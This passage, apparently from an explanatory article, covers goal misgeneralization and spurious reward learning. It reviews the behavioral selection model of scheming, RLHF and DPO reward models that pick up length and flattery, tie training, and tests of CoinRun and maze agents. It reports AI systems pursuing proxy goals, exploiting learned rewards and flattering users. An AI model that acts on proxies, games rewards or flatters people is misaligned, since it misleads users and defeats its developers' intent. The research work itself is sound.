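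In the comments, one reader disputed the argument that schemers are likely because many different long-term goals would lead to scheming. The reader objected that counting possible goals proves little without evidence about which ones neural networks tend to learn. Another noted that developers also shape motivations directly, by training on written descriptions of the desired character, which is hard to fit into a model based on selection. A third asked what happens if an AI keeps learning after deployment, and the reply was that the graph must then refer to influence at a particular time.

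The most serious objection is that a capable AI might change its motivations by reflecting on them. In a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, the author accepts that the model leaves this out and that reflection might even be the main cause of AI motivations. The author also expects cultural processes, in which AI systems influence one another, to become important.

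Path dependence is a further difficulty, acknowledged in the original article. If an agent tries a trick early, gets caught and never tries it again, a subtler version of the trick can't gain influence later, however much reward it would earn. The agent's final motivations then depend on the order of events, so a single causal graph predicts them poorly.

Selection explains only part of the result of the tool-use experiment. The link from cue to search could grow because it led to rewarded searches in training. But selection does not explain why programming cues had so little effect on the same factual questions, where they were equally good predictors. That difference probably comes from associations the model had learned before this training began.

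## When the reward is learned from human preferences

In the coin game and the tool-use experiment, the reward was correct, but the agent learned the wrong mechanism. Programs can't reliably score many of the things people ask of a language model, such as a tactful reply or a clear summary. Developers therefore train on people's comparisons of answers, which can introduce a spurious factor into the reward as well.

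Suppose people watched pairs of recordings from the coin game's training levels and marked the better run in each pair. A network fitted to their choices could learn to reward closeness to the wall, because the better runs end there. Moving the coin in later training levels would not correct an agent trained on this reward, since running to the wall would still earn the most reward.

### From pairs of answers to a reward

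Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has two stages. In the first, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, typically a language model that outputs a single number *r*, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)),

where σ is the same logistic function as in the two-mechanism example. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. In the second stage, an algorithm such as PPO changes the language model so that its answers score higher.

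Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It compares the language model with a frozen earlier copy, the reference policy, and uses

β log( π(answer) / π_ref(answer) )

as the answer's reward, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the two models give to the answer. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula with this reward trains the language model directly.

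Neither RLHF nor DPO records why an annotator chose an answer. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) lists length, politeness, formatting and agreement with the user as factors that often correlate with annotators' choices. It cites earlier studies in which models trained by one of these methods exploited length and flattery. Length is spurious when the extra words add nothing, and flattery is spurious when the user's opinion has no bearing on the right answer.

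The length of an answer can become correlated with annotators' choices in two ways. They may favour the longer of two equally good answers, or good answers may tend to be longer. The difference affects what the model learns.

### Rewards that pass their tests

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was an early systematic study of this problem. It used three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which a program used to label pairs of runs. The runs came from a competent policy with varying amounts of random noise, so they ranged from good to very poor.

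The researchers fitted a small network to 52,326 pairs per task and tested it on 1,770 pairs from separate runs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
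| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the learned reward gave the failing policy 45.0 points on average and the successful one 3.4, so reinforcement learning did not cause the failure.

The feeding task shows how this can happen. Let *x* be how many centimetres the spoon is in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The right reward for position is −|*x*|, which is highest at the mouth. In most training runs the spoon approached from the front, where −|*x*| and −*x* are the same. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, −|*x*| is −10 but −*x* is +10. The learned reward for position was close to −*x*, and the robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. The test pairs contained few such positions, so they could not expose the error, but reinforcement learning led the robot to them because it maximises the learned reward.

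In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Speed had a slight positive correlation with the true reward in the training runs, and the network had learned a slight positive weight for it. The arm spun much faster than in any training run, so this small weight produced a large score.

Joint angles and speeds don't affect the true reward in the reaching task, so Tien and colleagues call them distractor features. Removing them from the reward model's input greatly improved the resulting policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors left in. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because the network used the spoon's position, a causal factor, incorrectly. Knowing which factors are causal and which are spurious is therefore not enough to tell whether a reward model uses the causal ones correctly.

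Held-out accuracy was also a poor predictor of policy performance when the researchers added errors to the labels. With one kind of random error, the reward model did at least as well on test pairs as with perfect labels, but the resulting policy was far worse. Hiding a causal factor was just as damaging. When the reward model could not observe the food on the spoon, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy that also could not observe the food succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward.

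These were small networks that learned from a fixed set of comparisons. Tien and colleagues suggest collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, which would add labels for the states it has started to visit. They tested a simpler remedy, penalizing the policy for leaving the training data, and it made performance worse.

### The weight on a spurious factor

How much a model relies on length can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Describe each answer by two numbers, or features: *c* for its quality and *s* for its length. For each pair, subtract the rejected answer's features from the preferred answer's to get the feature difference Δ = (Δ*c*, Δ*s*). The policy gives each answer a probability proportional to e raised to the weighted sum of its features. Let θ be the change in the weights since the reference policy. The DPO loss for one pair is then

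−log σ(*m*), with margin *m* = βθ·Δ.

This is the logistic loss from the earlier classifier example. Moya and colleagues point out that a linear reward model has the same loss, with β = 1 and reference weights of zero, so the derivation covers both methods.

Gradient descent moves θ in the direction β(1 − σ(*m*))Δ. For small margins, σ(*m*) is about ½ + *m*/4. Substituting this and averaging over all pairs gives

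(β/2)μ − (β²/4)Σθ,

where μ is the average of Δ and Σ is the average of ΔΔᵀ, which contains the average squares and products of the differences. Learning stops when this expression is zero:

Σθ = (2/β)μ.

Apart from a constant, this is the formula for the best linear separator, with μ in place of the gap between two environments. Like the separator, it can give a factor weight merely because that factor correlates with another.

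Now set β = 1, let both average squares be 1, and write ρ for the average product of Δ*c* and Δ*s*, which is roughly their correlation. Solving the two equations gives

θ_*c* = 2(μ_*c* − ρμ_*s*) / (1 − ρ²)

θ_*s* = 2(μ_*s* − ρμ_*c*) / (1 − ρ²).

Two terms in the second line can put weight on the spurious factor. The term μ_*s*, a mean difference, arises when preferred answers are longer on average. The term −ρμ_*c* comes from the correlation between the spurious and causal factors.

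| Mean difference (quality, length) | Correlation | Learned weights (quality, length) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | (0.2, 0.2) |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.5 | (0.27, −0.13) |
| (0.1, 0.05) | 0.5 | (0.2, 0) |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 | (0.13, 0.13) |

In the first row, preferred answers are longer even though length is unrelated to quality, which suggests that annotators like length for its own sake. Training then pushes the policy toward longer answers as strongly as toward better ones.

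The second row shows leakage on its own. Preferred and rejected answers are equally long on average, yet the learned reward gives length a negative weight. Better answers in this data tend to be longer, so the preferred answers would be longer too unless annotators were penalizing length. The policy learns to favor shorter answers too.

Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weight is generically nonzero whenever there is a mean difference or a correlation. The exceptions, in which the two routes cancel exactly, make up a vanishingly small share of all possible values of μ and Σ. The third row is one of these exceptions, but it can arise under plausible conditions. If annotators respond only to quality, and the difference in length is on average half the difference in quality, then preferred answers that are better by 0.1 are longer by 0.05, and the two routes cancel. So in this simple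 model, the policy doesn't necessarily favour length just because good answers tend to be longer.

In the fourth row, length still gets weight even though the annotators are unbiased. Here *c* and length are equally noisy measures of the quality that annotators respond to. Combining them predicts the annotators' choices better than *c* alone, so both get the same weight. This case is probably more realistic, since a language model has no perfect internal measure of quality.

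More pairs from the same source would make the estimates of μ and Σ more precise, but μ and Σ themselves would not change, so the weights would stay the same. These weights cause harm when the correlation changes. In the first row, the average margin in training is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04. If preferred answers in deployment are shorter by 0.1 instead of longer, the average margin becomes 0.02 − 0.02 = 0, and the policy no longer scores the better answer higher on average.

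The derivation assumes that training changes the weights but not the features, though a real network can change both. It also assumes that margins are small. The approximation to σ is off by less than 0.02 for margins between −1 and 1, but in simulations with larger margins the formula underestimated the spurious weights until Moya and colleagues corrected for the flatter slope of σ.

### Training on ties

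They propose adding ties to the training data, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious factors. Each answer in a tie has the same chance of being labeled "preferred". The loss stays the same, and ties are treated like any other pair.

Random labels on pairs of equally good answers can train a policy not to prefer the longer one, because the logistic loss corrects a confident error more strongly than it reinforces a confident success. Suppose the policy favours the longer answer in such a pair with a margin of 2. A label that agrees pushes the margin up with strength 0.12, and a label that disagrees pushes it down with strength 0.88. The margin therefore shrinks on average until it reaches zero, where the pushes balance. Since the answers are equally good, the policy can reach zero only by giving up its preference for length.

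In the linear model, let a fraction α of the pairs be ordinary and the rest ties. Ties add nothing to the mean difference, because their labels are balanced, and nothing to the quality part of Σ, because their quality is equal. They add only to the average square of the length difference. The solution becomes

θ = (2α/β) Σ_mix⁻¹ μ, with Σ_mix = αΣ + (1 − α)Σ_tie.

If 25% of the pairs in the first row of the table are ties whose length differences have variance 1, the weight on quality is still 2 × 0.75 × 0.1 / 0.75 = 0.2, but the weight on length is 2 × 0.75 × 0.1 / (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.15. If the variance is 4, the denominator rises to 1.75 and the weight on length falls to about 0.09. When the mean difference in length then reverses, the average margin is 0.011, compared with zero without ties.

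Ties also help in the second row, where leakage had distorted both weights. With the same 25% of high-variance ties, the weights move from (0.27, −0.13) to about (0.22, −0.05), closer to the (0.2, 0) that quality alone would produce. With several correlated spurious factors, the proof needs an extra condition to rule out ties that strengthen the leakage.

The tied answers need not be exactly equal in quality. In one simulation they differed slightly, with a variance of 0.1 compared with 5 for the spurious features, and the spurious weights still shrank about as much as the formula predicted.

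### What ties did in neural networks

Moya and colleagues then tested a neural network, which the linear formula does not cover. A hidden quality value determined the preferences. The network received a scrambled mixture of ten noisy causal inputs, ten spurious inputs and one shortcut that tracked quality with much less noise. This setup resembles the fourth row of the table, with the shortcut as the better measure of quality.

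When the test reversed the spurious correlations, the network ranked only about 25% of pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs made almost no difference. When ties made up 25% of the data, accuracy on this test rose to about 70% once the training set was large enough, and accuracy on ordinary test pairs stayed about as high. The network still relied somewhat on the spurious factors, since it was about 45 percentage points more accurate on pairs where they pointed to the correct ranking than on pairs where they pointed to the wrong one, down from about 70 points without ties.

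The test with a language model used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, and 5,000 pairs of invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, including street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees, had no effect on the label but went almost perfectly with quality in training. (Real guests may care about a building's age, so some of these details are spurious only because the experiment defines them that way.)

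Ties made up 30% of the data in the version that included them. In informative ties, one hotel, chosen at random, had the best spurious details and the other had the worst. In uninformative ties, the spurious details matched the small remaining difference in quality.

| Training data | Same correlations as in training | Correlations removed | Correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
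| With uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Adding ties also added training pairs, which could explain part of the gain. But runs with informative ties did almost ten points better under reversed correlations than runs with the same number of the other kind. In a separate series of runs, accuracy under reversed correlations rose by 11.4 points when only 10% of the data were ties, and by 22.3 points when 50% were.

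There is good evidence that ties can weaken a strong, deliberately planted correlation in a small model. This work did not test whether they reduce flattery or padding in a large model trained on real human choices.

### Choosing which ties to use

In a follow-up to this work, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, examined which ties are worth the computing time. In the linear model, a tie with margin *m* and spurious difference *d* pushes the weights with average strength

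(β/2) tanh(*m*/2) *d*.

If the policy is already indifferent between the two answers, *m* is zero and the tie has no effect. The exact benefit of a tie also depends on how the other training pairs respond to the push, and calculating that requires the curvature of the loss and a measure of spurious reliance.

A rule that uses fewer resources is to run the policy on every candidate tie and keep those with the largest margins in either direction. If spurious differences follow a bell curve of the same shape as in the ordinary pairs, the expected benefit of a tie with margin *m* is proportional to *m* tanh(*m*/2). A tie with a margin of 2 therefore has about 12 times the expected benefit of one with a margin of 0.5. The paper proves that no other rule using only margins does better on average, as long as the ties have a small total weight in training.

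Training gives ties more weight than that, so the researchers also tested the rule in practice. On a hotel task similar to the earlier one, 500 ties with large margins gave 92.1% accuracy under reversed correlations, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, the safer of two real answers was always preferred, and in training it usually contained more copies of an emoji. Selecting ties by margin raised accuracy on this task from 59.3% to 68.4%. The advantage shrank as the number of selected ties approached the size of the pool, because both methods then select mostly the same ties.

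The rule works less well when some pairs treated as ties contain one answer that is better than the other. If the policy correctly favors the better answer, the margin will be large and the rule will tend to select that pair. Training on it would then weaken the policy's response to quality. The experiments largely avoided this problem by making each tie from a single answer, for example by deleting its emojis. On ordinary text, someone should check the pairs with the largest margins by hand before training on them.

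### Who decides that two answers are equal

The main objection to tie training is that annotators may judge ties by the same misleading cue that distorted their other choices. We can see the effect in the linear example by starting from weights of (0.2, 0.2), where annotators value length as much as quality, and again making 25% of the pairs ties.

If the annotators use the same mixed standard for ties, they will call two answers equal when one is better and the other is longer by the same amount. The policy already gives such answers equal scores, so the margins are zero and the weights stay at (0.2, 0.2). The result is worse if annotators look only at length. Their ties then match in length and differ in quality, and with a variance of 1 the weight on quality falls, giving (0.15, 0.2).

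The method's developers accept that ties cannot take a model beyond the best judgement available. They intend it for models that learn the wrong goal from correct labels, and treat wrong labels as a separate problem. They also point out that annotators can spend more effort on ties than on ordinary comparisons. A careful reviewer who still makes some mistakes may recognize padding, and ties chosen by that reviewer will reduce the weight the model gives to length. The model will still rely on any cue that also misleads the reviewer.

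They also argue that giving close pairs balanced labels is safer than asking for a winner in every one. When two answers are nearly equal, even a slight preference for longer answers could decide most of the choices, which would increase the mean difference in length. A tie with balanced labels doesn't add to that difference.

This reply is reasonable, but the experiments do not test it. Programs constructed the ties and kept quality equal or nearly so. A useful first trial would be to have one group of annotators mark ties quickly and another slowly, then compare how much each set of ties reduces a known bias.

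### What the alternatives require

Other methods differ in what the developer must know in advance. The simplest require the developer to name the spurious factor and measure it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these, including a length-regularized version of DPO that counteracts the advantage of longer answers, and ODIN, a reward model with separate outputs for quality and length. Both address length directly but do nothing about spurious factors that nobody has named.

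A developer who can name a factor could also collect pairs in which the better answer has less of it, but this can overcorrect. Suppose that in the first row of the table, a quarter of the pairs are like this, with preferred answers that are shorter by 0.5 on average. The mean difference in length becomes 0.75 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = −0.05. If Σ stays the same, the weight on length becomes −0.1, and the policy now prefers short answers. Ties don't have this problem, because their effect fades as the margin approaches zero.

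The paper's own method, CausalRM, works without anyone naming the factor. It splits the reward model's internal description of an answer into a causal part and a non-causal part, and computes the reward from only the causal part. A second network is trained to predict the annotators' choices from the non-causal part, while training also adjusts the split to make those predictions fail. Another term in the training objective ensures that the two parts together contain enough information to rebuild the original description, and a penalty limits how much information each part carries.

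In tests on mathematics and dialogue, CausalRM reportedly ranked answers more accurately than existing reward models and was less sensitive to length and flattery. But it's not clear why the split should separate causal from spurious factors in general. If length predicts the annotators' choices, the second network can use it, so training pushes length out of the non-causal part. The rebuilding term then favours keeping it in the causal part. Only the penalty on information counteracts this, and it does not distinguish useful spurious factors from useful causal ones. As with the disentangled representations discussed earlier, separating the two requires some outside information.

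| Method | What the developer must know in advance |
|---|---|
| Length-regularized DPO | That length is the problem, and how to measure it |
| ODIN | The same |
| Pairs in which the better answer has less of the spurious factor | The factor, and which answer is better |
| Tie training | Which answers are equally good; the pairs must also differ in the spurious factor, but nobody has to name it |
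| CausalRM | Neither the factor nor any ties, but the split may put a predictive spurious factor in the causal part |

The work needed for tie training depends on how the developer makes the ties. If the factor is known, a program can change it directly. If the developer only suspects a factor, a language model can rewrite an answer in a different length, tone or format, and a reviewer can check that the quality has stayed the same. Pairs that annotators have already marked as equally good take even less work, and they may differ in ways that nobody thought to list.

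## Testing which factor a trained agent uses

Ranking the factors and analysing the reward only produce predictions. To check a prediction, a tester has to change something in the trained agent's environment and record what the agent does. In the coin game, the tester has three mechanisms to separate, because an agent does equally well in training whether it heads for the coin, heads for the end wall, or simply moves right.

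### A procedure for one factor

For the coin's position, a test could go like this:

1. Write down the rival mechanisms and what each would do after the change. If the coin lies halfway through the level, an agent that heads for the coin stops there, while an agent that heads for the wall or just moves right runs past it.
2. Change that factor alone. Generate the level from the same seed, so that the platforms, saws and background stay the same.
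3. Make sure the level still has a solution. A coin that no jump can reach tests nothing.
4. Record both goals, and failures of skill too: whether the figure took the coin, whether it got to the right-hand end, and whether it died or got stuck. If we count only coins, falling into a chasm looks the same as ignoring the coin.
5. Run a baseline that cannot respond to the factor. An agent that pays no attention to coins still bumps into some of them.
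6. Decide in advance how many levels to run, and repeat the test on agents from separate training runs.

Testers can also make changes that should have no effect. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, to navigate small mazes written as text. They mirrored, rotated and transposed the mazes and swapped the start with the goal, none of which alters the difficulty, and found no significant difference in performance. If such a change does affect performance, the agent relies on a factor missing from the tester's list.

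### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues ran the original version of this test. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents from several training runs behaved the same way.

The baseline was a policy to which the coin is invisible, so that it takes the coin only when its path happens to cross it. The real agents missed the coin less often than this baseline. The coin must therefore have had some influence on them, although they had never seen it anywhere but at the end, and it isn't quite accurate to say that they ignored it. (Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels already made the agents much better at fetching it.)

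Langosco and colleagues counted how often the agents died or got stuck in levels like those used in training. This showed that the agents played well when the coin was in its usual place. A tester who repeats the experiment should count the same failures in the test levels, to see directly whether the agents still play well when the coin is moved.

### How many levels are enough

Suppose the invisible-coin baseline takes 40% of the moved coins, and an agent that heads for the coin would take 90%. (Both rates are invented.) Run eight levels, and conclude that the agent heads for the coin if it takes at least six. An agent that ignores the coin passes this test with probability

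28 × 0.4⁶ × 0.6² + 8 × 0.4⁷ × 0.6 + 0.4⁸ = 0.050,

and an agent that heads for the coin fails it with probability 0.038. Eight levels are enough to separate these two hypotheses with at most a 5% risk of either error.

Small effects need far more. Langosco's agents did better than the baseline, so a tester may want to know whether a rate of 50% really differs from 40%. With the same two risks, the usual approximation for the number of levels in each condition is

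*n* = (1.645 + 1.645)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 530,

or 1,060 runs in total.

Running each level twice from the same seed, once with a visible coin and once with an invisible one, greatly reduces the number of runs needed. Levels in which both runs end the same way give no information about the difference. If the agent takes the coin only when it is visible in 12% of levels and only when it is invisible in 2%, the difference is again 10 points, but about 146 levels (292 runs) are enough.

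Testing on more levels shows more precisely how this one agent behaves, but gives little information about the next agent from the same training procedure. If five out of five separately trained agents run past the coin, up to 45% of training runs could still produce an agent that doesn't, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### The policy and the value estimate can follow different proxies

Langosco and colleagues tested the coin agent's policy (the actor) and its value estimate (the critic) separately, although the two share most of one network.

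To test the critic, the researchers compared its value estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The maps are weaker evidence than the comparison because they describe the effect of tiny changes to pixels, and the researchers found it hard to tell whether a highlighted region raised or lowered the value.

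To test the actor, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the figure touched the wall. A policy that pursued the same proxy would have stopped there or come back after passing through. The figure kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, so the true rate for these agents is probably at least 97%.

So the critic had learned to value the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. The policy probably learned this because each episode ended as soon as the figure touched the coin, so it had no reason to learn to stop. "The agent runs to the wall" fairly describes the behaviour in ordinary levels, but not the mechanism in the policy. No row of the factor table corresponds to that mechanism, because moving right doesn't require a landmark. A tester who looked only at the critic would have predicted the wrong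 behaviour at the permeable wall.

### Position, colour and shape in a maze

In a second game, the agent controlled a mouse that had to find cheese, which always lay in the upper right corner of the maze during training. When the cheese lay somewhere else, the agent went to the corner anyway. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the cheese at a random spot inside a corner region, which they enlarged for each new agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. By then, an agent that went to the corner would often miss the cheese even in training, so agents can keep using a proxy even when a fair number of training levels contradict it.

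The agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of 102 cases, excluding those where the red line lay on the way to the gem. If sampling is the only source of error, the agent's true rate is likely between about 82% and 94%.

This test compares the influence of colour and shape, because each object has only one of the original goal's two properties. Yellow outweighed the diagonal line for this agent, but the agent may still respond to shape, and other agents may weigh the two differently. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually counted for more than colour. Their test was much larger. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, then offered each agent all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Crosses had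 the strongest effect and black the weakest, so the result depends on which colours and shapes the tester picks.

The agents' choices were also surprisingly orderly, although nothing in training required this. If we give each object a score and use the difference between two scores to predict which object an agent will reach more often, the prediction is right for about 90% of pairs not used to fit the scores. Agents that first learned to reach one object and then another kept some preference for the features of the first, so the list of suspected goals should include the goals of earlier training stages.

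### When several factors change at once

Changing two factors together can hide an effect as well as exaggerate one. Suppose an agent uses the artwork on the end wall to find its way, and the tester moves the coin and also changes the artwork. The agent now wanders about, which makes it more likely to find the coin. Its success rate might rise from 40% to 70%, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it heads for the coin. If the tester had moved only the coin, the rate would have stayed near 40%.

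One solution is to test every combination: neither change, each change alone, and both. Another is to vary many factors at random, independently of each other. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) did this with AI agents that shop online. For each product category, the researchers generated 500 versions of a page with eight products. They shuffled the positions, assigned labels such as "Sponsored" at random, and altered prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Position then has no systematic relation to price, so a statistical model can estimate each factor's effect even though all of them change on every page.

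Varying the factors independently gives the average effect of each, which can mislead when one factor matters only in combination with another. If an agent follows the wall only while no coin is on the screen, the average effect of the wall will look moderate. To find this rule, the tester has to compare the wall's effect in levels with and without a visible coin.

### A cue that really is useful, up to a point

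In Keys and Chests, the third game of Langosco and colleagues, the agent earns reward for every chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The correlation between keys and reward is therefore not purely spurious. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth fetching another key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests.

The agent collected every key before it opened the last chest, even though half of the keys were useless. This detour lowers the agent's return if later rewards count for less. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

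By the definition of a causal factor, a key is causal only while the agent holds fewer keys than there are unopened chests. Any further key is irrelevant. The agent did not learn when keys matter, and it rarely had the chance to in the training levels. A test should vary the number of keys and the number of chests separately and count the keys the agent collects beyond those it needs.

Arghal and colleagues found a similar attraction in their language model. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key in every run. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze, with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs there, compared with 76% in the same maze without a key. With about 100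 runs in each condition, that difference could easily be chance, but the preference for the path with the key probably isn't. The model had no training in these mazes that could have taught it to value keys, so Arghal and colleagues suspect it learned the association from text about games.

### A wrong goal or lost competence

An agent that scores badly after a change may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may have lost the ability to act competently. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in the same agent. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that it doesn't know at the start, and in training it can follow a partner that visits them correctly. It got stuck in one place when the researchers flipped its view upside down. When they instead replaced the partner with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent moved skilfully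 around obstacles and kept following the partner, even though its observations included the penalties it received. It scored much worse than an agent that moves at random.

Langosco and colleagues express the distinction formally by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ, the recorded path of the agent. One explanation treats the policy as an agent that pursues some reward *R*. The other treats it as a device *d*, a fixed rule from observations to actions that has no goal. Each explanation averages over its candidates:

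*p*_agent(τ) = Σ_R *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*)

*p*_device(τ) = Σ_d *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

where η is the weight each candidate gets before anyone has seen the trajectory. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward in the test environment is low and *p*_agent is on average greater than *p*_device.

The test used a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Each possible reward corresponded to one goal square, and the devices could react only to the type of square directly ahead. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so smaller numbers mean a better explanation.

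| Trajectory | As an agent | As a device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, random steps until it meets the old route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

When the agent pursues the wrong goal, its path is about eight million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The method also correctly classifies the lost agent as a device, but by a much smaller margin.

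A program constructed these trajectories by rule, so the experiment did not involve a trained network. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it's hard to choose sensible weights η for a complex environment, and that the sums soon become too large to compute. The result also depends on the choice of devices. If they included the fixed rule "move right, and jump when something is in the way", the coin agent might well count as a device. In practice, recording whether the agent dies, gets stuck or reaches the suspected goal serves the same purpose.

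Shah and colleagues give a wider definition that doesn't require reinforcement learning. A model is capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well takes little training compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test environment, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal. To test whether the coin agent is capable of fetching moved coins, we could train it briefly on levels that contain them and see whether it learns much faster than an untrained network does. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also requires capability in both the old and the new environment, and shows that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals can lead to this failure.

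| Example from Shah and colleagues | What changed | Intended goal | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | The partner follows a wrong order | Visit the spheres in the right order | Follows the partner |
| Monsters | Episodes last 200 steps instead of 25, so the monsters run out | Collect apples and avoid monsters | Keeps collecting shields against monsters |
| Trees | The agent gets better at chopping, so trees become scarce | Chop at a rate the forest can sustain | Chops until nearly all the trees are gone |
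| Sums | The expression has no unknown variables, where the examples had two | Ask only for missing values | Asks "What's 6?" before it answers |

The monster experiment compared the agent trained on short episodes with two baselines, an agent trained on long episodes and a random agent. Once the monsters were gone, the agent trained on long episodes picked up shields about as often as the random agent, so it had stopped seeking them. The agent trained on short episodes collected more shields and fewer apples, but it still ate some apples, so it had learned something between the intended goal and the proxy.

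The sums involve no reinforcement learning. The prompt gave the model, Gopher, only ten worked examples. A fifth example, in which the language model InstructGPT explains how to shoplift, is doubtful. Developers had told raters to put helpfulness before harmlessness, so the raters may have rewarded such answers, in which case the fault would lie in the reward. Shah and colleagues also point out that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples prove that it can happen but are little evidence of how often it does.

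A mistaken picture of the environment can also cause bad performance. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the language model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. The 58% is a rough figure, because the reconstruction labelled only about 70% of squares correctly and its errors may not be the language model's own. Still, it suggests that in many failures the model had the right goal but an inaccurate map of the maze.

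### Retraining on subsets of the features

An agent may fail in an altered level only because the level has become too hard. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) checks for this by training extra policies that each see only some of the features. If the original agent fails in the altered level but a policy trained without a certain feature succeeds, the level can be solved, and the agent's use of that feature is a likely cause of its failure. If every policy fails, the level may be unsolvable.

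The method starts from critical states, in which the agent's value estimate is higher than in any state it could move to next. It sets one feature at a time to an unusual value and runs all the policies for a few steps. One network learns all the extra policies at once, using a mask that hides a random subset of features in each training episode.

One test used a taxi that picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. Gajcin and Dusparic added a description of the passenger that correlates with the destination. They then trained a policy to rely on the description by scrambling the destination. The method examined 16 critical states, with about nine alterations of each, and flagged the four in which the taxi was about to drop the passenger off. It flagged none of the pick-up states, where the destination doesn't matter. In the other test, a car had learned to copy the car ahead. The method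 flagged the state in which the light was red and the car ahead drove on.

The method found errors that its developers had planted, in tasks with five or six features. The taxi test used four of the 32 possible subsets of five features, and each additional feature doubles the number of subsets. A person also had to work out from the flagged states which features the agent should use where. The method then reported no errors in the retrained policies, but in the traffic task the new training also included cars that ran red lights, and that change alone might have stopped the copying. For an agent that sees only pixels, someone would first have to extract the features.

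### Evidence from inside the network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of Langosco's maze agents, which had been trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares of the upper right corner. They first looked at its behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the path forks, with the cheese one way and the corner the other. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model could predict its choice from three distances in the maze with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was closer in a straight line, even when the number of steps to it was the same. The agent pursues either goal depending on the maze, so a single label such as "goes to the corner" is too crude.

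About halfway through, the network computes 128 channels, each a map of 16 by 16 numbers. Eleven of them had high values where the cheese was. To find out whether the agent used these channels, the researchers overwrote them with values from a different maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% is the baseline, since it measures the disturbance from everything else in the channels.

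Raising just one of these 32,768 numbers also often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. But moving the real cheese steered the agent more reliably than editing all eleven channels did, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

Interventions like these can show that an internal quantity affects behaviour, but not that the researchers have found every such quantity. The interpretation also remains somewhat open. The channels that track the cheese's location are not by themselves a preference for cheese, because a map of where it is would be just as useful to an agent that avoided it.

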